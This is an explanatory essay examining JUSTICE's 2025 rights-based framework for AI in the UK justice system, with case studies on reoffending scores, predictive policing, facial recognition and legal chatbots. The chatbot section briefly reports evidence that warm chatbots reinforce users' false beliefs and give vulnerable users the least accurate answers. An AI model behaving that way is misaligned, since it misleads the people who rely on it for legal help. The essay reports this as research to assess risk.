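# JUSTICE's rights-based framework for AI in the UK justice system (2025)

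## What is the report, and why does it start from legal rights and not AI ethics?

*AI in our Justice System*, by Adams Bhatti (2025), is a policy report published on 30 January 2025 by JUSTICE, a British law reform charity. It sets out a framework for people who build, buy or use artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK's courts, police forces, law firms and public bodies. Under the framework, a tool must aim to advance at least one core goal of the justice system, and everyone who designs, develops or deploys it must act responsibly towards human rights and the rule of law (the principle that law applies equally to everyone, including the government). JUSTICE starts from rights and duties that already exist in law, whereas most guidance on AI rests on ethical principles such as fairness and transparency.

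Sophia Adams Bhatti led the report. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at JUSTICE, ran the work inside the charity, and Holli Sargeant helped with research and drafting. The law firm Pinsent Masons supported the project from conception to launch. Five outside experts, including two professors and two barristers, gave feedback without endorsing the conclusions. The report is intended for legal practitioners, policymakers and developers, who have the power to shape the system. JUSTICE also hopes that the public will use the framework to check what those people are doing.

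### What counts as the justice system, and as AI

JUSTICE defines the justice system as all the people, institutions and services that advise on, enforce and administer the law. Adams Bhatti divides it into four parts. Administrative justice concerns how the state treats people, for example in decisions on benefits, housing and immigration. Criminal justice runs from investigation and arrest through trial and sentencing to rehabilitation. Civil justice deals with disputes between people, businesses and other organisations, from complaints about damaged goods to large claims between multinationals. Family justice covers private disputes, such as those over arrangements for children after a separation, and cases in which a local authority seeks to take a child into care.

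Most of the institutions Adams Bhatti describes belong to England and Wales, so the label "UK" is slightly too broad. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and prosecutors, and she notes that many justice powers are devolved. Her conclusion describes the struggles of the justice system "in England and Wales".

JUSTICE's framework adopts the definition of AI used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The framework applies this definition broadly, to everything from automated processes that follow fixed rules to deep learning and generative AI, which writes text or makes images. This stretches the definition, because a fixed-rule program does not obviously infer anything. But there is good reason to include such programs,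 since a person wrongly refused a benefit is no better off because the program was simple.

The newer systems do raise special difficulties for lawyers, because legal decisions need both reasons and someone to answer for them. Adams Bhatti takes her account of these difficulties from a 2023 government white paper. AI systems can adapt, and people cannot easily discern the patterns they form from data, which makes the systems' results hard to explain. They can also act with some autonomy, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

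### Is it the first?

JUSTICE calls its work "the first rights-based framework to guide AI use across the UK justice system". Two earlier documents are similar enough that the claim should be checked against them.

On 30 March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, the report of its inquiry into AI in England and Wales. The peers looked at tools that help the authorities to discover, deter, rehabilitate or punish offenders (Law Society of Scotland, *Peers warn of risks from unregulated justice system AI*, 2022). Human rights were central to their concern, and they warned that such tools could undermine a range of rights and put fair trials at risk (UK Parliament, *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*, 2022). They wanted a new national body and a mandatory register of public sector algorithms, with penalties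 for refusing to comply (Legal Futures, *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*). But the inquiry centred on crime and mostly on the police, and those proposals were for government to carry out. They did not give developers or court officials a test to apply to a particular tool.

The other document is harder for JUSTICE to dismiss. In December 2018, a commission of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), adopted a charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. The charter has "ethical" in its title, but the first of its five principles is respect for fundamental rights. The commission addressed the charter to all member states, including the UK. Adams Bhatti cites it for its warning about litigants who are less familiar with digital tools.

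JUSTICE offers some evidence that no similar framework existed before its own. Its researchers searched two academic databases, arXiv and Constellate, and sorted the papers on AI and law by keyword. They counted 1,360 on the judiciary, 634 on policing and none on the justice system as a whole. The search covered research papers, so it provides little evidence about parliamentary reports or intergovernmental charters. JUSTICE does seem to have produced the first rights-based framework made for the UK that covers police, courts, ministries and law firms together, but its claim to be first holds only with those qualifiers.

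### Two pressures

JUSTICE published the report at a time of years-long court delays and overcrowded prisons, when many people with legal problems could not get advice. Stephanie Needleman, JUSTICE's legal director, described the system as "currently in crisis" in Scottish Legal News' *JUSTICE proposes rights-based framework for AI*. Adams Bhatti traces part of the problem to the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012, which sharply reduced state help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. In so-called legal aid deserts, people who qualify for free help cannot find anyone to provide it.

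The other pressure came from a government keen on AI. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, said she was very interested in what AI could do for efficiency and productivity in the Crown Court. Adams Bhatti writes that inaction has consequences too, and she expects AI to be used increasingly as a tool for reform. But she worries that changes aimed at efficiency can weaken the system they are meant to help. She also points out that the developers are often large international companies, which have more information and power than the officials who buy from them and which answer first to their owners or shareholders.

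### The case for rights

Her argument begins with the purpose of the justice system. Courts keep state power in check, the police must stay within the law, and lawyers help people use their rights. A tool that weakens human rights or the rule of law therefore defeats the purpose of the institution that adopted it, however much time it saves. To link human rights to the rule of law, she relies on the judge Lord Bingham, who held that it is not enough for public authorities to follow the letter of the law if that law fails to protect people's basic rights.

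Most writing on AI starts from ethical principles instead of legal rights. Adams Bhatti reproduces a 2023 survey in which Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues counted the principles in 200 AI guidelines from around the world. Transparency and related principles appear in 165 of them, reliability and safety in 156, fairness and non-discrimination in 151, and dignity or human rights in 81. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because the survey lists privacy (137 guidelines) and non-discrimination, which are also human rights, under separate headings.

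Adams Bhatti's stronger complaint is that different organisations use the same ethical word to mean different things. JUSTICE reviewed a number of statements of principle and found a wide range of meanings for "fairness". The UK government's white paper uses it to cover preventing both unlawful discrimination and unfair market outcomes. Google includes discrimination that is undesirable but not necessarily unlawful. Meta includes the equitable distribution of advertisements, and collecting data on age, gender and race to check a system for discriminatory effects. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, refers to considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders. Adams Bhatti also lists the EU AI Act's ban on manipulating people into decisions they would not otherwise have taken, which is an odd example because the Act is binding legislation.

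The entries under "safety and security" support her point better than these meanings, which arguably differ without conflicting, so a careful company could honour them all. Google favours openness, so that outsiders can find and report flaws, while OpenAI favours holding back some publications, so that hostile actors cannot exploit them. A court that asked its supplier to follow "safety principles" would not know which approach it had requested.

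She argues that rights have this problem to a lesser degree. Democracies already recognise them, parliaments have debated them, and courts have interpreted them case by case and can enforce them. A company cannot redefine the right to a fair trial. The same goes for the principles of public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Officials must make sufficient enquiries, act reasonably and avoid "fettering" their discretion, which means committing in advance to how they will decide. The idea behind that last rule is centuries old, but it applies well to machine learning, because an official who follows a risk score in every case has stopped using the judgment that the law requires.

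### The law behind the three goals

From this body of law JUSTICE draws three goals, against which it wants people to measure any AI tool.

Equal and effective access to justice means that people can use their rights in practice. Adams Bhatti bases it on Article 6 of the ECHR, the right to a fair trial, and Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, and traces the idea back to Magna Carta. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on most Convention rights, including Article 6, in UK courts, but Parliament left out Article 13 because it considered that the Act itself provided the remedy.

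The second goal, fair and lawful decision-making, has the broadest legal basis. Article 6 of the ECHR requires courts to be independent and impartial, and public law stops officials from exceeding their powers or using them arbitrarily. Some rights, such as the ban on torture, are absolute, while the state may limit qualified rights only in accordance with the law, where necessary for a legitimate aim, and proportionately. For equality, Adams Bhatti cites the Equality Act 2010 and Article 13 of the ECHR. The second citation should be to Article 14, which bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. The Equality Act applies more widely, covering private businesses as well as the state, and requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality.

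Openness to scrutiny rests mainly on open justice, a principle of the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. Lord Hewart famously expressed the principle in 1924 when he said that justice must be seen to be done. Adams Bhatti notes that it is wider than the public hearing that Article 6 guarantees. She also draws on the Nolan Principles, which set standards of conduct for people in public office, and the Peelian Principles of policing by consent. These are ethical codes, and nobody can sue on them alone, so JUSTICE's foundations are somewhat more mixed than its contrast between rights and ethics suggests.

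### Can rights be as vague as ethics?

Qualified rights need balancing in each case, so "proportionate" can seem as vague as "fair". For example, Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, does not give a software developer a limit on how many faces a police camera may scan.

The best reply is that courts can settle what the word means. They ask a fixed series of questions, give reasons, and bind later decision-makers, whereas nobody has the authority to rule that Google's reading of fairness is wrong. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal decided that the force had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Other forces could learn something definite from that ruling, but it came about three years after South Wales Police began using the technology.

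This reply assumes that somebody can bring the case. Adams Bhatti writes that rights and remedies are theoretical for many people, partly because of intimidating processes and lack of funding. The advantage of rights over ethics is that they can be enforced, so that advantage is weakest for the people JUSTICE most wants to protect. Regulators can act without waiting for an individual to sue, but she records criticism that the regulation of equality and human rights is itself failing. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, concluded in September 2026 that existing rules are ill-equipped to prevent or respond to the risks AI poses to human rights. That finding doesn't make ethics a better starting point, but it does mean that an approach based on existing rights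 still needs a good deal of new legislation.

### Private suppliers and the AI convention

The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, such as courts, ministries and police forces. A company that writes software for them is usually not one. Adams Bhatti concedes that a private vendor may breach human rights yet fall outside the Act, leaving the injured person without recourse. Baroness Chakrabarti raised the same gap with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at a hearing in February 2026, whose transcript the Joint Committee on Human Rights published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan correctly said that equality law covers private bodies, particularly as employers, but this did not answer her question about the Human Rights Act.

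A better answer available to JUSTICE is that the public body using the tool stays bound, whoever built it, and can pass its obligations on to the supplier by contract. In *Bridges*, the police had to answer in court for their use of the technology. The Act also covers private bodies when they carry out functions of a public nature, and data protection law applies to both companies and public bodies. The remaining difficulty is a company that sells a legal advice chatbot directly to the public, with no public authority involved.

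The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on AI and human rights, might narrow that gap. When the UK signed it, the Law Gazette reported that it requires states to assess the risks and impacts of AI systems in both public and private use. Adams Bhatti cites the convention as proof that the UK already accepts human rights as a standard for AI, and writes that the UK has ratified it.

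That is wrong, because the UK signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it. JUSTICE states this on its website, where it is preparing a roadmap to ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database still showed no UK ratification in October 2026. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to come into force. A signature signals political intent, which is less than Adams Bhatti claims, but her main case for rights does not depend on this point.

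Ministers have not said when the UK will ratify the convention. Narayan told the Joint Committee that he saw no significant obstacles, only an extensive programme of work. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked for a date in the House of Lords, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, gave none. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she said that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and leaves states broad discretion over how to apply it.

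That discretion extends to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Narayan called the UK's choice "still an open question". For now, a British firm that sells legal chatbots to consumers must obey data protection, equality and consumer law, but it can choose whether to accept JUSTICE's wider duty to uphold human rights.

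## What do the two requirements ask of someone who wants to use AI?

Anyone who adopts JUSTICE's framework must first say which of the justice system's goals an AI tool will advance. They must then look for the harm it could do, and act on what they find for as long as the tool is in use.

### The goal-led test

A proposed use of AI can advance one of the three goals by solving an existing problem or by improving the system in some other way. Adams Bhatti wants people to ask whether it does, first when they have the idea, then throughout design, testing and deployment, and again when they upgrade or replace the tool. Asking repeatedly makes sense because a tool's purpose can drift after a public body has bought it.

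She expects the test to weed out change for its own sake, effort spent on unimportant problems, and software that would entrench an existing fault. Speed and savings count only when they help to achieve one of the three goals, usually by reducing delay. Access to justice includes getting an outcome in a reasonable time, so software that shortens the queue by scheduling hearings better would pass. A program that only let a benefits office send out refusals faster would not.

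In practice, many tools can pass this test. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) points out that a gain for one group in the justice system often depends on or produces a gain for another. While courts have long backlogs, the seller of almost any time-saving product can argue that it will reduce them. The wording of the test adds to the difficulty, because Adams Bhatti asks in one place for "a clear objective" of improving a goal and in another whether the tool is "advancing" one. A sincere aim would satisfy the first version, but the second requires evidence of results. The second is more useful because any supplier will claim to have a good objective.

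JUSTICE proposes uses of AI for each goal. For access to justice, AI could help people without a lawyer draft documents in the form a court requires, or translate for people who do not speak the court's language. For decision-making, the examples include software that identifies victims and perpetrators in images of child sexual abuse, which speeds up the work and reduces how much of the material staff have to see. JUSTICE also cites American researchers who measured how often judges' written opinions linked men with careers and women with families, though measuring a bias does not by itself make decisions fairer. To make courts more open, AI could transcribe judgments and remove names from them, so that overburdened courts can publish more.

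### The duty to act responsibly

The second requirement applies to everyone in the "supply chain" of a tool, from the developers to the officials who buy it and the people who use it. The Ministry of Justice understands human rights and the rule of law in depth, but a software company may have little experience of either, and its engineers may not know that they need to design for legal rules such as the one against fettering discretion. Adams Bhatti therefore makes those who know more responsible for setting clear expectations and boundaries for the rest.

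However, the engineer is also responsible. The company knows things about its product that the ministry cannot see, so neither can do the assessment alone. In earlier work on government outsourcing, JUSTICE found that standards slipped when officials took a "hands off" approach to contractors.

In the executive summary, she calls for an obligation to pause, rethink, redesign or even stop if significant risks to human rights or the rule of law appear, but later she writes only that an assessment must include the possibility of doing so. She thinks people can overcome many of the risks if they spend the time and money and are honest about a tool's limits. Where they cannot manage a risk and its impact is too serious to ignore, she wants a red line, meaning a suspension until someone resolves the problem.

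### Seventeen risk factors

Adams Bhatti lists 17 risk factors at three levels, and accepts that the boundaries between the levels are not always clear.

| Level | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| Technical: from the technology itself | Poor or incomplete data; algorithmic bias; uncertain or unpredictable methods; hallucination (false or invented output); opaque models |
| Individual: to the person affected | Threats to fundamental rights; irreversible detriment; barriers to access to justice; inequality of arms and digital exclusion; lack of transparency about AI decisions; lack of accountability for AI decisions |
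| Systemic: to the justice system as a whole | Unlawful or arbitrary use of power; stagnating legal development; entrenched discrimination; unequal access to technology; lack of accountability for decision-makers; loss of public trust |

In law, poor data can mean judgments that a higher court later overturned, or judgments without the context that explains them. Experienced lawyers allow for these problems, but a model may not unless someone has carefully curated its training data. Uncertain methods cause harm when an official treats a probability as a fact, for example in deciding whether to take a child from its parents. AI systems can be opaque because deep learning is complex or because suppliers keep trade secrets, and a better contract can remove only the secrecy.

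Irreversible detriment is harm that no one can undo. If software puts a hearing in the wrong slot, the court can move it. A person wrongly imprisoned can get compensation but not the lost time, so an error rate that is tolerable in scheduling may be intolerable in a tool that influences sentencing. Barriers to access are harder to spot. If a tool wrongly predicts that someone's good claim will fail, that person may never bring it, and no court will see the mistake.

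Lack of accountability includes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output without checking it. Adams Bhatti notes that training helps, but heavy caseloads make even skilled people more likely to accept that output. Having a human make the final decision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

The least obvious risk on the list is that the law will stagnate. Courts change the law when somebody argues that an old rule does not fit a new case. AI tools that learn from past decisions may settle on one interpretation, and if most lawyers and litigants take their advice from such tools, fewer will bring the cases that might have changed the rule. An assessment that looked only at individual users would miss this risk. Adams Bhatti offers no evidence that the law has begun to stagnate in this way, and a lawyer could just as well use AI to find a novel argument.

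### Twelve questions and a legal chatbot

The report's annex lists twelve prompt questions. The first four cover the problem the tool addresses, the goal it serves, its benefits and its risks. The next three cover whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the risks can be mitigated, and whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The last five cover the assumptions behind the risk assessment, the effect of the remaining risks on individuals and the system, the tool's limits, plans for monitoring, and whether another strategy, including doing nothing, would be better.

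Adams Bhatti says the twelve questions are meant to start a discussion and are not a binary scoring matrix. *Justice UK publishes report about AI in the justice system* (2025), a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, does call them a matrix. Because the questions are not scored, two careful teams could answer all of them and reach opposite decisions.

A chatbot that gives legal advice to the public is a good test case for the two requirements. Adams Bhatti discusses two, Contend Legal and DoNotPay. DoNotPay is an awkward example of the technology's promise, since an article she cites reports that the company faced a $193,000 fine in a crackdown by American regulators.

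The Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, estimates that 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional help, or get help that is late or inadequate. A chatbot is cheap and available at any hour, so offering one is plainly aimed at access to justice.

JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab at the University of York have since studied how people use chatbots for this purpose. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes their survey of 3,287 people, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these people, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help with it. The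 researchers also asked for the chatbot conversations, and 77 people shared some.

Many of the 77 asked about their rights over faulty goods, tenancy deposits or dismissal. Others wanted a complaint letter, or a script for a phone call with a bailiff. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but a smaller share had consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). It is unclear from the survey whether chatbots replaced solicitors or whether people used chatbots because they could not afford a solicitor.

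Everyone in the sample was online, so the one-in-six figure probably overstates use in the whole population. The researchers have not yet studied the quality of the chatbots' replies, and a wrong answer does not meet a legal need. Ellen Lefley's remark in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) that AI is "clearly meeting some unmet legal need" therefore goes further than the evidence.

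Adams Bhatti's list of chatbot risks includes hallucination, leaks of confidential data, automation bias, people abandoning valid claims because of bad advice, a possible lack of anyone to hold accountable, and damage to public trust. She also predicted that chatbots would give outdated answers after large changes in the law. Researchers at the Open University found that some chatbots still described the old divorce law after fault-based divorce had ended in England and Wales in April 2022.

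In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. The tools' overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. When asked about a builder who does a bad job, Gemini advised withholding money, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistake to look for than to how often current chatbots make them.

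The York research points to dangers that Adams Bhatti left off her chatbot list. Many people wanted comfort as well as legal help, and JUSTICE cites evidence that warm chatbots are more likely to reinforce false beliefs and give the least accurate replies to users who sound most vulnerable. Use was also uneven among people with a recent legal problem. Of those aged 18 to 24, 26% had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, and users were more likely to be male and in work. Unequal access to technology is one of the 17 risk factors, but Adams Bhatti does not list it for chatbots.

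Chatbots may also be adding to the courts' workload. County court claims in England and Wales rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. JUSTICE describes the link with chatbots only as a correlation, since the courts were also recovering from Covid and the starting figure was low. If chatbots do contribute, they help some people get to court but make others wait longer.

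Developers can reduce some of these risks. Adams Bhatti describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a legal database and gives them to the model along with the user's question. This reduces invented law but doesn't eliminate it, as tests of lawyers' research tools have shown. Developers can also make the model's output less random, or have the tool return only links to articles written by people. The last option is the safest but the least helpful, because a worried tenant would have to read the articles to find an answer.

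Even when AI gets the law right, its help has limits. The University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor* describes a law clinic client, Sharron, who had learned her rights from AI but still needed advice on how to act on them, including when to avoid court.

Questions about monitoring are the hardest to answer well. The Legal Services Board's review describes a "gatekeeper gap", in which regulation protects the client of a lawyer who uses AI but not a person who uses AI directly. Legal regulators have no power over consumer AI products from unregulated providers. Of the 234 documents in the review, 58% were guidance and only 8% were binding regulation. In a survey of 1,000 adults that the Legal Services Board (2026) published with the review, 57% preferred mandatory regulation to voluntary standards alone.

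Question twelve, on alternatives, would be better placed near the start, because nobody can weigh a chatbot's errors without knowing what its users would do otherwise. The Legal Services Board's review similarly notes that the calculation is not straightforward if the alternative is no help at all. Most chatbot users in the York survey had some alternative, though it may have been only a relative or a search engine. City AM's *Law Society calls on government to launch free AI legal tool* reports that the solicitors' professional body has proposed another option, a free service modelled on the NHS 111 health line. A government service would at least be subject to the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty.

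Based on these answers, a developer could probably justify a chatbot that helps with tenancy deposits, cites its sources and sends difficult cases to an adviser, but would struggle to justify one that plans strategy in disputes over children, where a mistake may be irreversible.

But the York study was about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The goal-led requirement covers AI "developed for use in the justice system", and nobody developed ChatGPT for that or bought it on a tenant's behalf. Nobody would therefore work through the twelve questions, so a very common use of AI for legal help falls largely outside the framework.

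### Who decides that a risk is significant?

A tool passes the goal-led test if it serves one goal, even if it damages another. The second requirement should reveal the damage, but Adams Bhatti does not rank the goals or explain how to weigh them against each other. The rules on absolute and qualified rights help with part of this, but leave much to judgment. For example, a court that uses AI to anonymise judgments can publish more of them, at some risk of exposing a child's name, and the framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

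JUSTICE does not define "significant". Severity and reversibility give a rough scale, but JUSTICE sets no probability or degree of harm at which a team must stop. The people who make that judgment often want to sell the tool, so relying on their assessments is odd given JUSTICE's own warning about companies' profit motive. JUSTICE praises West Midlands Police's Data Ethics Committee as a useful model for oversight, and writes that academics, regulators and ombudsmen can provide independent challenge. But it does not make outside review a condition of using a tool, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore the framework.

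She also leaves open whether "absolute black boxes" belong in the justice system, although her wording suggests she would like to bar them. A general ban would be too broad, because it would cover large speech-recognition models, whose transcripts anyone can check against the recording even though nobody can fully explain how the model produces them. It would be more sensible to bar opaque models where a person is entitled to reasons for a decision, and to allow them where someone can check the output independently.

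Adams Bhatti anticipates some of these criticisms. She calls the framework "deliberately simple", says it would be naive to think it sufficient on its own, and promises detailed work on each area of practice. This is a fair defence of the missing threshold, because one number could hardly suit both corporate litigation and child protection. It is a weaker defence on self-assessment and sanctions. Developers in every area of law have an interest in approving their own tools, and she could have recommended independent review for all high-risk uses without waiting for further research.

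### What the law already compels

Parts of the duty to act responsibly are already law. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. In its audit guidance, *Governance and accountability in AI*, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects the organisation to record the purpose of its AI system in that assessment. This is close to the first of JUSTICE's twelve questions.

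The law also requires a pause in some cases. Under Article 36 of the UK GDPR, an organisation must consult the regulator, the ICO, if its data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it has not mitigated. The ICO says organisations cannot go ahead until they have done so. It may then issue a warning, according to the business guidance *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*. The organisation still makes the first assessment, and it need not consult the ICO if it concludes that it has reduced the risk. But a regulator or court can later find that the assessment was inadequate, and no one has that power under JUSTICE's framework.

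In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal declared that the force's impact assessment did not comply with the Data Protection Act 2018 and that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the ruling as guidance on public bodies' duties to find and address discrimination by algorithms. The court held that the police should have done what they reasonably could to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased, and that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not relieve them of that duty. This comes close to Adams Bhatti's view of the supply chain, and courts can enforce it.

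The equality duty would not normally apply to a firm that sells a legal chatbot to consumers. Data protection law would, but its impact assessments cover the risks of handling personal data and are a poor way to check whether the legal advice is correct. Neither law requires a developer to consider whether a tool could hold back the development of case law, or to show that the tool would improve the justice system.

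## Do the examples from policing, courts and administration support the framework?

Adams Bhatti illustrates her 17 risk factors with six case studies and several shorter examples. In some, a court or regulator found that somebody broke the law. In others, researchers found only that software makes mistakes, or makes them more often for one group than another. A framework built on legal rights needs examples of the first kind, but she does not always distinguish them from the second.

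### Reoffending scores

Judges in several American states consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Adams Bhatti relies on *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Adams Bhatti correctly reports that the rate for Black defendants was nearly double.

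She leaves out the reply from the developer, then called Northpointe, that a score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own data support this, since among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides can be right when one group has a higher overall rate of reoffending. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in group B, and that a high or low score carries the same meaning in each group:

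| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly scored high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Northpointe's defence corresponds to the top two rows and ProPublica's complaint to the last. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

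false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the people a risk score labels high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both, an imperfect score cannot have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups. Better programming will not change this. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, but it counted new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily, some of that gap comes from policing.

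Under British equality law, a claimant could use the difference in false positives to help show that a score puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage. The public body would then have to justify using the score as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, and the developer's figures would be part of its defence. The law does not settle in advance which of the two measures should take priority.

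Adams Bhatti writes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court urged "judicial scepticism" about COMPAS scores, but she does not mention that the defendant lost. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the court held that a judge could consult the secret score without violating due process, so long as the judge received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. A British example would have been more useful, such as OASys, the risk assessment system that prison and probation staff in England and Wales have long used.

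### Crime forecasts

Predictive policing software, such as PredPol, uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. According to Adams Bhatti, PredPol's use in the United States showed that the police disproportionately targeted Black people and other minorities, even though drug use was evenly spread across the population.

The evidence on drugs comes from a simulation. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's 2010 drug crime records to estimate where it would have directed police in 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. No officer in Oakland acted on these forecasts. Adams Bhatti also lists the article among her sources for criticism of predictive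 policing in the UK, perhaps because a British magazine published it.

A simulation can still show how a feedback loop would work. Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and the algorithm then rated further crime in those places as more likely. But in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler found that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols guided by the algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The result would look the same if the analysts were as biased as the algorithm.

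Adams Bhatti cites better evidence in her footnotes, but only to show that PredPol had become Geolitica. In that source, a 2023 investigation for The Markup, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of the software's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than one in 200 matched. A police force that knew this would have had good reason to reject the software under the goal-led test, before considering bias. Kent Police, which had tried PredPol, dropped it in 2018.

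She is right that a forecast cannot give an officer the reasonable grounds for suspicion needed for a search. But police do not need such grounds to send a patrol to a street, and none of these studies identified an unlawful search.

### Facial recognition

*Bridges* is much stronger evidence, but Adams Bhatti describes only the parts of the appeal that Edward Bridges won. The Court of Appeal allowed three of his five grounds, which concerned officers' discretion, the data protection impact assessment and the equality duty. It rejected his arguments that the police had interfered disproportionately with his privacy and that the lower court should have ruled on whether a data protection policy document was adequate. This mixed result is why Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, could call the judgment the first successful legal challenge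 to facial recognition technology, while another legal article was titled *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020). Adams Bhatti's reference to a risk of "disproportionate interference with privacy rights" is therefore misleading about the result.

The police broke the equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The ruling supports JUSTICE's argument, because it means a public body can break the law by ignoring a risk that turns out not to be real.

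For evidence of bias, Adams Bhatti cites *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and says that facial recognition is more likely to misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities. But *Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces as male or female, not programs that match faces to people on a watchlist. Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial programs on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

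Tests of police systems have produced more relevant results. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found no significant racial difference in the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police at their usual setting, though false matches of Black people rose at lower settings. In December 2025, the laboratory reported on the older algorithm police used to search stored images in the national database. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. Adams Bhatti's conclusion was therefore right about at least one British police system, though her source did not establish it.

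Her claim that Parliament had never explicitly debated facial recognition was out of date, because MPs had debated police use of live facial recognition in Westminster Hall on 13 November 2024, eleven weeks before JUSTICE published. The claim carries footnote 172, but the report's notes end at 166. She also describes the EU's restrictions as proposals under discussion, although the AI Act had become law in 2024 and its limits on live police use took effect three days after the report came out. Her underlying complaint was sound, because no statute dealt specifically with police facial recognition and a debate without a vote does not replace legislation.

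The police, however, won the next major court case. On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court dismissed their claim and found that the police had not breached either claimant's Convention rights.

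The judges contrasted the London policy with the one in *Bridges*. The London policy allows deployments only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to assess proportionality for each deployment, including any chilling effect on protest. The claimants objected that "operational experience", one of the factors used to identify a hotspot, was too vague. The High Court read the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, not one officer's hunch.

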